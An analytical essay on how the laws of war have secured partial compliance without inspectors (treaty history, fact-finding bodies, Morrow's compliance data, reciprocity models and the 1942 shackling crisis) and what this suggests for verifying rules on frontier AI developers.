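# How the laws of war gained compliance without inspectors, and what that means for AI norms

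## The laws of war and who checks that they are kept

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how states and armed groups fight. They forbid attacks on civilians and on homes, schools and hospitals. They require each side to care for the enemy's wounded and to treat prisoners humanely, and they ban certain weapons, including chemical and biological ones. A different body of law covers who was right to go to war, so an invader's captured soldiers have the same rights as the defender's.

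The laws of war are only partly an example of law that works without inspectors. No body can enter a battlefield or a command post at will and publish what it finds, but in wars between states, neutral visitors have the right to enter prisoner-of-war camps and speak to the prisoners in private. Compliance has also been uneven, with armies keeping some of the rules well and others hardly at all. The Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*, the website of a campaign that six governments and the Red Cross began in 2024, calls adherence to even the most basic norms "shockingly insufficient" and counts around 130 armed conflicts under way.

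### How the treaties grew

In 1859 the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in northern Italy, where thousands of wounded men lay without care. His campaign led in 1863 to the founding of what is now the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and a year later to the first Geneva Convention. The ICRC is a private organisation in Geneva that visits prisoners, traces missing people and talks confidentially to every side. The ten short articles of the 1864 convention made ambulances and military hospitals neutral, required armies to collect and treat the wounded whatever their nationality, and adopted a red cross on a white background as the sign for these ambulances and hospitals.

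The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 regulated the fighting itself. Their regulations on land war forbid poison, pillage, bombarding undefended towns and killing enemies who have surrendered, and they set out duties towards prisoners and the people of occupied territory. The conventions applied only if every state in the war had joined, so one state that had not joined could release all the others. This matters less today because, as Pejic (2016) notes in *Strengthening compliance with IHL*, lawyers now treat the 1907 conventions as a statement of custom, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

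A state joins a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally agreeing to be bound by it. A signature normally shows only that the state intends to ratify. Japan, for instance, signed the 1929 convention on prisoners of war but never ratified it.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which came between the Hague rules and that convention, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and it has no provision for checking compliance.

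One of the two Geneva Conventions of 1929 covered the wounded, and the other covered prisoners of war. The convention on prisoners banned reprisals against them and gave protecting powers a right to visit the camps. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits in answer to a violation, to make the other side return to the rule. A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one warring side's interests in the other's territory. Switzerland did much of this work in the Second World War.

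After that war, states rewrote the whole set. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. They forbid reprisals against these people, and an article common to all four sets minimum rules for civil wars. Every state has ratified them. Two Additional Protocols followed in 1977, the first for wars between states and the second for civil wars. Protocol I contains the rules that dominate current arguments about bombing. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Protocol I has fewer parties than the Conventions, with 174 states by July 2024, and Israel is not one of them.

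### Who does the checking

Armies do most of the checking themselves. The 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and try people who commit the gravest violations, and military prosecutors and courts-martial carry out most of the enforcement that takes place. The weakness is that the state investigating a crime is often the one whose soldiers committed it.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli missiles hit a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza and killed seven of the organisation's workers. The strike led to several of the available checks. According to Charles Garraway, in the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024), an inquiry by the Israeli military concluded that someone had mistaken one of the workers for a gunman. The army removed two officers from their positions and reprimanded three others. Notes from Poland reported that in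 August 2026 the army found no basis for going further. One of the dead, Damian Soból, was a Polish citizen, and Poland summoned the Israeli ambassador. In its *MFA statement* (2026), the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was "greatly disappointed" and pointed to a parallel investigation by Polish prosecutors. However, Israel had custody of the soldiers and the records, and it had closed its case.

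International criminal courts exist to deal with that problem. The Allies set up tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo after 1945, the United Nations created others for Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and in 1998 states adopted the statute of the permanent International Criminal Court. These courts judge individuals, usually years after the alleged crimes. They have no police of their own, so they need others to arrest the accused and hand over evidence.

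UN bodies also send commissions of inquiry, which can publish their findings but cannot make a state let them in. In September 2026 one of them, the fact-finding mission on Iran, accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in its conflict with Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, counts 79 of these mandates since 1963, five of which had the express consent of the state where the investigation took place. In Gaza, the UN was still asking for investigators to have access to the whole territory nearly three years after the bombing of homes from which hundreds of bodies were being recovered, according to an AFP report, *UN urges access for international investigators to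 Gaza after bodies found* (2026).

The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 entitles the ICRC to see prisoners of war privately and examine the conditions in which they are held, but the ICRC works in confidence and does not ordinarily publish what its delegates find. In civil wars, which are most wars now, it can only offer its services. Protecting powers have the same legal right of access, but they have almost vanished. *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015), a report prepared by the ICRC and the Swiss foreign ministry, found that states had used them very few times since the Second World War, most recently three decades earlier. Since 1929 the treaties have also provided for a formal enquiry into an alleged violation if a warring party requests one, but no such enquiry has ever begun.

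The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission is the one permanent body that states created to investigate violations of the laws of war. Protocol I provides for it, and it came into being in 1991, once twenty states had accepted its authority. It has fifteen independent experts. A state that ratifies the protocol must make a separate declaration to accept the Commission's authority, and by July 2024 only 76 of the 174 parties had done so. If both sides of a war have made the declaration, either can demand an enquiry. Otherwise the Commission needs the accused side's consent. It may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to.

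This design was a compromise between two camps at the 1974–1977 conference that drafted the protocol. One camp wanted compulsory enquiries, and the other regarded them as an intolerable intrusion on sovereignty. The Commission did not operate for a quarter of a century, and Braverman reports that many of its own members believe the second camp's conditions were meant to keep it from ever operating.

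The Commission has now acted twice, both times under a clause of the protocol that lets it use its "good offices", a diplomatic term for an outsider's friendly help in a dispute. The Commission reads that clause as free of the consent requirement. In April 2017 an explosion in eastern Ukraine hit an armoured vehicle belonging to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), killing a paramedic. The OSCE asked for an investigation, and the Commission assembled a forensic team. The OSCE (2017) announced the team's conclusion that the monitors had not been the target. The second case was the convoy in Gaza. Poland accepted the Commission's offer of help within days of the strike, and the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025) records that Poland received a confidential report in October 2024. No warring party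 made the request in either case, and in both cases at least one did not consent. Braverman welcomes this use of good offices but thinks it is open to legal challenge, partly because the Commission's own rules of procedure say that good offices follow an enquiry.

Missing consent only partly explains the Commission's long idleness. By the dates in Braverman's article, Ukraine accepted the Commission's authority in 1990 and Russia withdrew its acceptance only in 2019. For several years of their conflict, either could have demanded an enquiry into the other's conduct without asking permission, but neither did. Garraway's Lieber Institute article suggests that governments may avoid the Commission partly because public denunciation has become a weapon of war, and they can't use a confidential finding for that.

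### The meeting that states refused

By the 2000s the ICRC and many governments agreed that these arrangements were inadequate. The report that the ICRC wrote with the Swiss gave two reasons. The old procedures relied on states at war with each other agreeing to start them, and the Geneva Conventions, unlike other treaties that protect people, did not provide for regular meetings where members could discuss how the rules were working.

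Switzerland and the ICRC therefore held nine meetings with governments between July 2012 and April 2015, and more than 140 states took part. The plan shrank as the talks went on. An early list gave eleven possible functions for a new system, including country visits, urgent appeals, early warning and the examination of complaints. In 2013 states gave priority to three functions: periodic reports by each state on its own compliance, discussions of general themes, and fact-finding. By 2015 fact-finding was no longer part of the core plan, which was now a regular meeting of states with national reports and thematic discussions. Attendance would be voluntary, there would be no new treaty, and the system was to operate "in a non-politicized manner".

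Even this plan failed. Six days before the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent opened in Geneva on 8 December 2015, Russia submitted a rival draft on behalf of nine states. Pejic lists the others as Belarus, Cuba, India, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria, Tajikistan and Venezuela. The Lieber Institute's *Improving Compliance with IHL*, by two Red Cross lawyers, says their text "significantly watered down the original proposal". The conference could have settled the matter by a simple majority, though nobody can say how a vote would have gone. But it habitually works by consensus, and its drafting committee put consensus first, so a determined minority could stop the plan.

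The opponents' stated reason was that an annual review would come to resemble those of the UN Human Rights Council, where some governments resent the public examination of their records and consider the proceedings politicised. *Red Cross meet fails to agree on global plan*, an AFP story carried by Digital Journal, reports ICRC sources' reply that the meeting was never intended to publish details of particular countries' violations. The text of the proposal better supports the ICRC's position. But a forum can acquire powers that its founders did not give it, so a government with something to hide, or with many enemies, might reasonably have worried more about later meetings than about the first.

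States agreed instead to keep talking. The ICRC's *No agreement by States on mechanism to strengthen compliance* quotes Peter Maurer, its president at the time, calling the outcome "disappointing". Those talks broke down in late 2018, again because states could not reach consensus. Some governments have since reported on themselves without any mechanism. Britain published a voluntary account of how it implements the laws of war at home, Switzerland followed in 2020, and by late 2021 eight states had signed a pledge to do the same.

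In the most recent attempt to strengthen compliance, the 133 states that had by then joined the Global IHL Initiative issued a declaration at a conference in Jordan on 7 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), they promised to review their support for warring parties based on how those parties behave, and to back independent investigations in line with their legal obligations. Xinhua's account mentions no new body to check compliance. The pledge to review support is still useful because allies and suppliers can put pressure on warring parties by withholding weapons or money, without needing anyone's permission.

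People who want rules on the development of advanced AI have reason to study this history, because they face a similar shortage of checks. A rule might require a frontier AI developer, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable models, to test each model for dangerous abilities, or to stop training when a test goes badly. But the work happens in private data centres, and often only the staff know which tests they ran, which they skipped and what an unreleased model can do. A rival company or a foreign government has little to go on beyond the developer's word. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement without relying on its word, may improve, but governments and companies may want rules sooner than that. The laws of war are among the oldest cases of rivals agreeing to rules with little verification. They also give some warning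 of the politics to expect, since governments that had all ratified the Geneva Conventions could not agree to hold a voluntary meeting about them.

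## Which rules of war have been kept, and how often

No inspectors recorded who obeyed the laws of war, so researchers have to reconstruct the record from histories and old newspapers. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made the largest attempt. With Hyeran Jo and research assistants, he scored how each side behaved in the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991.

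Morrow published the main findings in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), and his book *Order within Anarchy* followed in 2014. The fullest counts are in draft chapters of the book that he presented at a New York University law seminar. They appear in *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), from the university's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ). The article and the book agree with the draft on the main points. Compliance is worse where more people can break a rule on their own, and enemies match each other's conduct more closely when both have ratified the same treaty. In both the draft and the book, compliance is best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians.

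### Scoring a war

A case in Morrow's data is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. Morrow left out pairs of enemies that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and he merged armies that served under one command, so Portugal's troops count as British. The team scored nine issues, but Morrow analysed one of them, the duty to declare war, separately because it arises only at the start of a war.

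For each case the team gave the violations a score from 1 to 4 for magnitude, meaning how bad they were, and another from 1 to 4 for frequency. Multiplying the two gives a number between 1 and 16. Morrow did not trust that number to mean that a 12 was twice as bad as a 6, so he sorted the cases into four levels:

- Full compliance: the sources report no violations.
- High compliance: the side committed only minor violations, or committed major ones infrequently.
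- Low compliance: major violations were common, but the side did not ignore the rule altogether.
- Noncompliance: major violations were so many and so frequent that the rule had no effect.

Of the 947 cases in the IILJ draft that are backed by evidence, 385 (41%) show full compliance, 306 (32%) high, 195 (21%) low and 61 (6%) none.

Nearly three-quarters of the cases are therefore in the top two levels, but "high compliance" is a generous label, since 266 of the 306 cases given it include major violations, such as killing prisoners or bombing civilians. Adding up Morrow's table gives 522 cases out of 947, or 55%, in which a side committed at least some major violations.

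The 41% also depends heavily on one issue, chemical and biological weapons. The team recorded full compliance whenever the specialist literature had no report of their use, which is reasonable because other researchers have investigated accusations of gas attacks thoroughly. But the team also assumed that every state could have made such weapons, so a state that never had any gets the same score as one that had stockpiles and didn't use them. Morrow's counts by issue imply that these weapons account for about 170 of the 385 cases of full compliance. Without this issue, the share falls to roughly 29%.

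### From poison gas to civilians

Morrow ranked the eight remaining issues after adjusting for each side's treaty status, form of government and relative power, and for several features of the war. The table follows his order, from best to worst compliance. The middle column comes from his unadjusted counts of warring pairs.

| Issue | Pairs in which neither side broke the rules | Who is usually able to break them |
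|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 79 of 102 | Only troops whose commanders issue the weapons |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 13 of 34 | Local commanders |
| Conduct on the high seas | 12 of 50 | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | 20 of 80 | Pilots |
| Protection of cultural property | 1 of 33 | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of the wounded | 2 of 59 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 6 of 85 | Individual soldiers |
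| Treatment of civilians | 2 of 90 | Individual soldiers |

The numbers in the lower half are tiny partly because of an assumption. When Morrow had evidence about only one side of a pair, he usually assumed that the other side had committed some violations on these four issues, because he thought even the best disciplined armies commit a few.

The broad groups matter more than the exact order. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), the technical companion to the draft, reports that compliance is clearly highest for the rules on chemical and biological weapons. It also reports that the differences among ceasefires, the high seas and bombing are small enough to be chance, as is the difference between prisoners and civilians, the two areas with the lowest compliance.

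Morrow explains the ranking by the scope for individual violations, shown in the table's last column, meaning how many people can break a rule on their own, without orders or special equipment. A soldier cannot use gas unless the army hands it out, but every soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender. To keep a rule like the one on gas, a government has to restrain itself and a few senior officers, but to keep the rule on civilians it has to restrain its whole army, usually where no superior is watching. Scattered violations also leave the enemy unsure whether anyone ordered them.

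This fits the ranking well, but there are only eight issues, and they differ in other ways. Morrow points out, for example, that civilians usually cannot hit back. His figures also show that the explanation covers only some violations. Among the cases with violations, half involved individuals acting against policy and half involved a probable or certain decision by the state. When individuals were responsible, the side still reached high compliance in 67% of cases and fell to noncompliance in 1%. When the state was responsible, the figures were 42% and 20%. Undisciplined soldiers can therefore weaken compliance with a rule, but 57 of the 61 cases of noncompliance were state policy.

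A limit on the very largest AI training runs is closer to the gas end of the ranking, because one engineer cannot start such a run alone. But a developer's leadership, or a government, could still choose to break the limit.

### Why bombing ranks so high

Aerial bombing is in the upper half of the ranking, which is surprising for a century that included the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo. It is more surprising because Morrow counts it as the only issue on which no treaty was ever in force. (Protocol I of 1977, with its general rules on attacks, came late in his period.) He scored conduct against draft treaties instead, chiefly a convention drawn up in Amsterdam in 1938 to protect civilians from "new engines of war", which no state ever signed. "Compliance" on this issue therefore means only that a side's conduct happened to match rules that were not binding.

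The average is good because Morrow included sides with only a few aircraft, leaving out just those with no air force or one that existed only in name. Ethiopia against Italy in the 1930s, North Korea against the United Nations forces and North Vietnam against the United States all count as compliant because they did not use their few aircraft to bomb civilians. At least one side broke the draft rules in 60 of the 80 warring pairs, but both sides broke them in only 27. Each side counts once, however many people it killed, so a side that burned dozens of cities can have the same weight in the average as an enemy with almost no means of bombing.

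The team also sorted attacks by method. It classed Syria's air raids on Israeli civilians on the first day of the 1967 war as aerial bombing, and Syria's artillery shelling of Israeli civilians from the second day on as treatment of civilians.

### What ratification adds

Ratification alone barely predicts compliance. Sides that had ratified the latest treaty on an issue complied fully in 41% of cases, compared with 40% for sides that had not. About 27% of cases in each group had low compliance or none. Joint ratification, in which both sides have ratified the same treaty, is hardly a better predictor, with full compliance in 42% of cases compared with 39% elsewhere.

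Averages that show no difference can hide effects that cancel out, so Morrow also estimated each factor's influence with the others held constant. In these estimates, ratification by one side was associated with better conduct only if that side was a democracy. Democracies that had ratified complied more than other states did, and democracies that had not ratified complied least of all. One possible reason is that elected leaders face political consequences at home for openly breaking a public promise. Bombing explains some of the non-ratifying democracies' poor record, since democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns and no treaty bound them. When Morrow excluded the bombing cases, the tendency of non-ratifying democracies to commit more violations shrank by about a third.

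Other governments behaved better only if the enemy had ratified as well. Signing a treaty without ratifying it had no significant effect on anyone.

Joint ratification mostly affects how closely enemies match each other's conduct. Under reciprocity, each side keeps a rule because the other does, and expects violations to bring violations in return. Morrow, who predicted the pattern from a game-theory model, measured how much a side's conduct worsened as its enemy's went from high compliance to noncompliance. In the IILJ draft, this response is 28% to 162% stronger under joint ratification, though a note to the passage gives the low end as 26%. The range is wide because it combines two comparisons. Compared with wars in which neither side had ratified, joint ratification strengthened the response by 26% for democracies and 43% for other states. Compared with wars in which only the responding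 side had ratified, the increases were 162% and 117%.

Much of the apparent effect of joint ratification comes from worse compliance in wars where only one side had ratified. On a scale from 2, where both sides comply fully, to 8, where neither complies at all, pairs of opponents with one ratifier averaged 4.2, compared with 3.8 where both had ratified and 3.7 where neither had. These are raw averages, and the group with no ratifiers contains all the bombing cases, so they don't show that treaties are useless. But they do show that two sides can match each other's conduct more closely without behaving better, because they match violations as well as restraint. Morrow estimates that joint ratification also makes full compliance more likely, though in the draft he describes this deterrent effect as noticeable rather than strong. The University of Michigan's summary of *Order within Anarchy*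 states more firmly that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity.

If each side reacts to the other, a simple comparison exaggerates the reaction. Morrow reran the analysis with a standard correction, which replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction from other variables, and responses under joint ratification were still about twice as strong. But he had few variables for the prediction, and the correction cannot rule out a common cause that he did not measure, such as hatred that makes both armies brutal.

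Violations tended to come early or not at all, and the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month. Once one side had broken a rule, the estimated chance that the other would break it within five days was almost five in six. That looks like retaliation, though Morrow concedes that the dates of first violations cannot prove it, and two armies that both began looting in the first week would produce the same pattern.

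He also looked for spillover, in which a side answers a violation on one issue with a violation on another, and found little sign of it. Of 28 correlations between one side's unexplained conduct on an issue and its enemy's on a different issue, only one was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. This weakly suggests that enemies can go on keeping one rule while another fails, which is encouraging for anyone designing rules.

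The issue made the largest difference, with compliance roughly one level lower on the four-level scale for the treatment of civilians than for chemical weapons. When both sides had ratified, a shift in the enemy's conduct from full compliance to none lowered compliance by about as much. Most other factors mattered less. Compliance was worse in wars with heavier battle deaths, among states that had started the war, and among losers. Stronger sides committed somewhat more violations, except when both sides had ratified.

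### The study that found no effect

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined all the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states that had not. The result was the same for democracies that had joined and for wars in which both sides had joined.

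*Covenants Without the Sword* found that strategy explained the killing of civilians. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims such as conquest. Valentino, Huth and Croco argue that states target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they measure. Valentino and colleagues studied the deliberate killing of civilians, whose treatment has the worst record in Morrow's ranking, while Morrow pooled eight issues, some of which have little to do with civilians. Morrow also let each issue have its own average level of compliance but estimated a single effect of ratification across all of them. His results could therefore show an effect even if ratification changed the treatment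 of prisoners or ships but not of civilians. His data also count the destruction of a city from the air under bombing, so it does not lower a side's score for the treatment of civilians.

Morrow compared pairs by treaty status on the four issues where individual soldiers can easily commit violations, including the treatment of civilians. Pairs in which both sides had ratified averaged 4.4 on the scale from 2 to 8, against 5.1 for pairs in which neither had. He concluded that joint ratification restrains conduct most on these four issues. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that it saves no civilians, unless the improvement comes from the other three issues, which it may. The gap between the averages is also not very reliable, because only 47 pairs in the comparison had no ratifier.

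The evidence on democracies is less contradictory than it seems. Valentino and colleagues found that a state's form of government did not explain how many civilians it killed. *Restraint or Propellant?*, an article on wars over the same years, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. The democracies in Morrow's study that were not bound by treaty, which had bomber fleets, fit the second finding fairly well.

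A later article, *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, argues that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners have ratified the treaties, because they then expect punishment from outside. If so, treaties could matter even if the fighting states' own membership does not.

### Do treaties change states or sort them?

States choose which treaties to join, so treaty members could behave better than non-members even if no treaty had ever changed a decision. A state that has no wish to use poison gas loses nothing by ratifying a ban, and when it later fights without gas, the statistics will make the treaty look effective. A state that plans to kill its prisoners has reason to stay out of a treaty that protects them. This selection problem affects every comparison of members with non-members. Jana Von Stein's 2005 article "Do Treaties Constrain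 or Screen?", which Morrow cites in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, takes its title from this problem.

Germany's prisoner-of-war camps in the Second World War show how hard it is to separate the effect of joint ratification from that of a state's other motives. Germany and its main Western enemies had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, repeats the book's figures that about 4% of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers. Morrow's account of joint ratification predicts this difference. But Germany was also fighting a war of extermination in the east, and it might well have starved its Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

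In the introduction to *Order within Anarchy*, James Morrow writes that ratification "screens out" governments that will not respect limits, and that treaties are useful partly because they let each side know what to expect of the other. He does not claim that treaties make states kinder. The legal scholar Eric Posner draws a blunter lesson from the book. In a short notice, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, he writes that governments follow the law when it serves their interest, mostly because they would lose more from retaliation than they would gain from a violation.

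Screening can still be useful, because a government that knows which enemies have refused a rule can prepare for them. But ratification is informative only if states can realistically refuse. Chilton observes that, now that almost every state has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, old ratifications reveal less and less about present intentions. He adds that, on Morrow's theory, forcing reluctant states to join a treaty is a mistake, because their ratification then provides no information. An AI safety pledge that every developer signed under public pressure would be uninformative for the same reason.

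The null result of Valentino and colleagues is more striking because states chose whether to join the treaties. If humane governments were more likely to join, members should have killed fewer civilians even if the treaties themselves did nothing, but they apparently didn't. So membership does not seem to have restrained states on this issue, or even to have identified the more humane ones. However, governments expecting savage wars may have joined in the hope of protecting their own people. That would hide a real effect of the treaties, and a comparison of members with non-members cannot rule it out.

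### How far to trust the numbers

People who commit atrocities tend to hide them, and governments invent atrocities by the enemy, so Morrow preferred academic histories written decades later by historians who had already sifted some of the evidence. Even so, he sometimes had to score a case on a single sentence or an inference. If two armies exchanged very few prisoners after heavy fighting, for example, he inferred that the captors had killed men who surrendered or let them die. He graded the quality of the evidence for each case, then repeated his main analysis with the weaker cases counting for less, and again without the cases that rested on assumptions. The main patterns held up. In *Statistical Gore*, Morrow (2014) acknowledges that he tried and discarded many other versions of the analysis, some of which he put online. Chilton nonetheless finds the account of the tests "often opaque",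 even for readers with statistical training.

The team counted only what happened while two states were fighting, so its data on Germany's war with the Netherlands end on 14 May 1940, after four days. They leave out the five years of occupation that followed, when most Dutch Jews were deported to their deaths. Each world war also supplies dozens of warring pairs, while a small war may supply only one, so the averages lean towards two very unusual conflicts. Both studies leave out civil wars.

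Neither study can show how armies would have behaved if the laws of war had never existed. By the twentieth century nearly every government knew some version of them, and a state that had not ratified a treaty could still have absorbed its rules from military custom or from fear of what neutrals would think. If so, comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers understates the rules' effect. Selection biases the comparison the other way, because states already inclined to comply are more likely to ratify, and nobody knows which error is larger. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, used survey experiments partly because studies of past wars had produced conflicting results and their limits had stalled progress.

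The scores also cannot show whether one side held back because it feared what the other would do, which is the mechanism Morrow thinks matters most. Each score sums up a side's conduct over an entire war. Two enemies' scores were within one level of each other in more than 90% of cases, but this shows only that they behaved about equally well or badly. Evidence of the mechanism has to come from what commanders in particular wars knew and decided at the time.

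## How reciprocity restrains armies and when it breaks down

Armies often have something to gain by breaking the laws of war. Killing prisoners saves food and frees guards, and gas can drive soldiers out of a trench that weeks of shelling failed to clear. Reciprocity restrains an army when its commanders expect the enemy to retaliate in kind and think the retaliation would hurt their side more than the violation would help it. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which two sides choose again and again whether to keep a rule or break it.

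### The arithmetic of retaliation

The simplest version needs five quantities:

- T is what a side gets in a round when it breaks the rule and the enemy keeps it.
- R is what each side gets when both keep the rule.
- P is what each side gets when both break it.
- d is the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a gain next round is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now.
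- p is the chance that the enemy notices a violation.

Each side prefers breaking the rule alone (T) to mutual restraint (R), and mutual restraint to mutual violation (P).

Suppose both sides follow the harshest possible policy, keeping the rule until they notice a violation and then breaking it in every later round. A side that violates once gains T − R immediately. If the enemy notices, the violator gets P instead of R from the next round on. The first of those losses counts for d(R − P), the second for d²(R − P), and so on, and the endless series adds up to d(R − P)/(1 − d). The enemy notices only with probability p, so the expected loss is p times that sum. Restraint pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition

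p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a violator gains 2 immediately but loses 18 in future payoffs if the enemy notices. Deterrence therefore requires p, the chance that the enemy notices, to be at least 2/18, or about 0.11. An enemy that would notice only one violation in nine can deter them all, provided that its retaliation is certain and permanent. These numbers are invented, but they show why rules can survive with poor verification. The result also depends on how much a government values future payoffs. If d falls to 0.6, because the government is desperate or expects the war to end soon, the loss shrinks to 3 and p must be at least 0.67. If d is below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough.

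In war, each side also reacts to imagined violations, as when a stray shell hits a hospital and the other side assumes it was deliberate. Suppose each round carries a 5% chance of such a false alarm. The chance of getting through 20 rounds without one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If retaliation is permanent, two armies that would never break the rule first will probably have abandoned it by the twentieth round. The prospect of false alarms also weakens deterrence, because an army gains less from restraint that is likely to collapse anyway. In the example, the p required for restraint rises from 0.11 to about 0.21.

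A milder policy is to retaliate for a few rounds and then return to the rule. A false alarm then causes a few bad rounds instead of ending restraint for good. But real violations are also punished less. If retaliation lasts three rounds, the enemy must notice about 41% of violations to deter them, even without false alarms. If it lasts only one round, no rate of detection is high enough. The best length is a compromise between limiting the damage from false alarms and deterring real violations, and every length works less well when each side has worse information.

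Clear lines help because they raise p and lower the rate of false alarms. A rule against any use of gas is easier to enforce than a rule against excessive use, since an army is unlikely to mistake ordinary shelling for a gas attack, and its enemy would struggle to disguise one as the other.

### Three games at once

The repeated game treats an army as a single player. In the IILJ draft, Morrow replaces that game with three linked problems: how warring states deal with each other, how opposing soldiers deal with each other, and how each state controls its own soldiers.

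Between states, a government weighs how much a violation would improve its chance of winning the next battle against how much it would add to the losses from fighting. On some issues neither side gains by violating, so they hardly need an agreement. On others only one side gains, and an agreement will probably fail because the other side cannot retaliate in a way that hurts. Reciprocity helps most when both sides gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's. Even then, the risk of violations grows as one side nears victory, because each battle matters more and a defeated enemy cannot retaliate. But if a violation is already worthwhile on the first day of the war, a government has no reason to wait, which fits Morrow's finding that violations tended to come early or not at all.

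In Morrow's model, soldiers calculate differently because they meet enemy soldiers at random and almost never meet the same one twice. They do not fear that a man they cheat will retaliate later, so they act on what they expect the next enemy to do. Some break the rule out of what Morrow calls temptation, for instance to loot. Others break it out of what Morrow calls vulnerability, because they would rather keep the rule but fear being the only ones who do.

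In a worked example based on Morrow's model, the same two armies can fight a fairly restrained war or a lawless one, depending on what soldiers expect at the start. Morrow sets mutual restraint at 0 and mutual violation at a loss of 1 for each soldier. Suppose the temptation is 0.2, the loss from keeping the rule against a violator is 1.2, and soldiers' personal reluctance to violate is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only 20% of soldiers would break the rule against an enemy who was certain to keep it. But Morrow's equations then have three solutions, in which about 28% of soldiers violate, about 72% do, or all of them do. The 72% solution is a tipping point. If soldiers start out expecting a lower rate of violation and adjust to what they encounter, violations settle at about 28%, and if they expect a higher rate, everyone ends up violating.

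In the Pacific war, Japanese soldiers sometimes showed a white flag to lure Americans into the open and kill them, and American troops responded by ignoring white flags and no longer taking prisoners. In Europe, American medics began carrying weapons after repeated German attacks on them, although this put their protected status at risk. Neither response needed an order from above, and an agreement with the enemy government could not alone have reversed either one.

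The third problem is discipline. A government that wants its soldiers to comply has to pay for monitoring them, and it loses the use of every soldier it locks up. In the model, the government monitors them closely enough to deter all violations if detection is cheap, and doesn't monitor them at all if detection is expensive. Real armies are less extreme, but they have an incentive to overlook crimes that are expensive to investigate.

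These problems make one another worse. When prisoners die at the front, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a government ordered the killings, tolerated them or failed to prevent them. Early in 1942 Japan, which had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, announced that it would apply it with the necessary changes. The Allies could not see into the camps and had to judge the promise by what happened on the battlefield. The right response depends on the cause. If killing prisoners is policy, the other government has to respond with a policy of its own, but if soldiers are acting against orders, it should press their commanders to control them. Reacting too strongly may start a spiral that nobody wanted, while doing nothing may teach the enemy's commanders that they need not bother with discipline.

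### The shackling crisis of 1942

On 19 August 1942 British and Canadian troops raided the German-held port of Dieppe in northern France. The raid was a disaster, and the Germans captured about 2,000 men. They also found the raiders' order to tie prisoners' hands to stop them destroying documents. Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* quotes a Canadian gunner who remembered instructions to bind a prisoner's thumbs behind his back and loop the cord around his neck.

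On 2 September Germany threatened to shackle the prisoners it had captured at Dieppe. Britain replied that there was no order to tie prisoners' hands and that it would rescind any that existed, and Germany dropped the threat (Malpass, 2016). On the night of 3 October, a few British commandos raided Sark, in the German-occupied Channel Islands. They tied the hands of several captured Germans and shot some who tried to escape.

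This time Germany acted, manacling 1,376 prisoners, 107 of them officers, at noon on 8 October. It spared chaplains, medical staff and the sick and wounded. The British cabinet decided the same day to chain an equal number of German prisoners from 10 October. Germany replied that it would chain three times as many, according to IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942), a set of cuttings from The Times. Britain went ahead. Time's *Men in Manacles* reported that officials in Britain and Canada searched jails and courthouses for handcuffs.

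Each side thought the other had broken the law first. Churchill argued in the House of Commons on 13 October that the 1929 convention covered only prisoners in secure custody (Hansard, 1942). On this view, commandos could tie a man's hands during a fight, but Germany could not chain men in a camp to punish something they had not done. This argument also counted against Britain, because the Germans it had handcuffed had not done anything either, and the convention forbade reprisals against prisoners whatever the provocation. Churchill said his government had felt forced to handcuff them to protect its own men, and he offered to stop as soon as Germany did.

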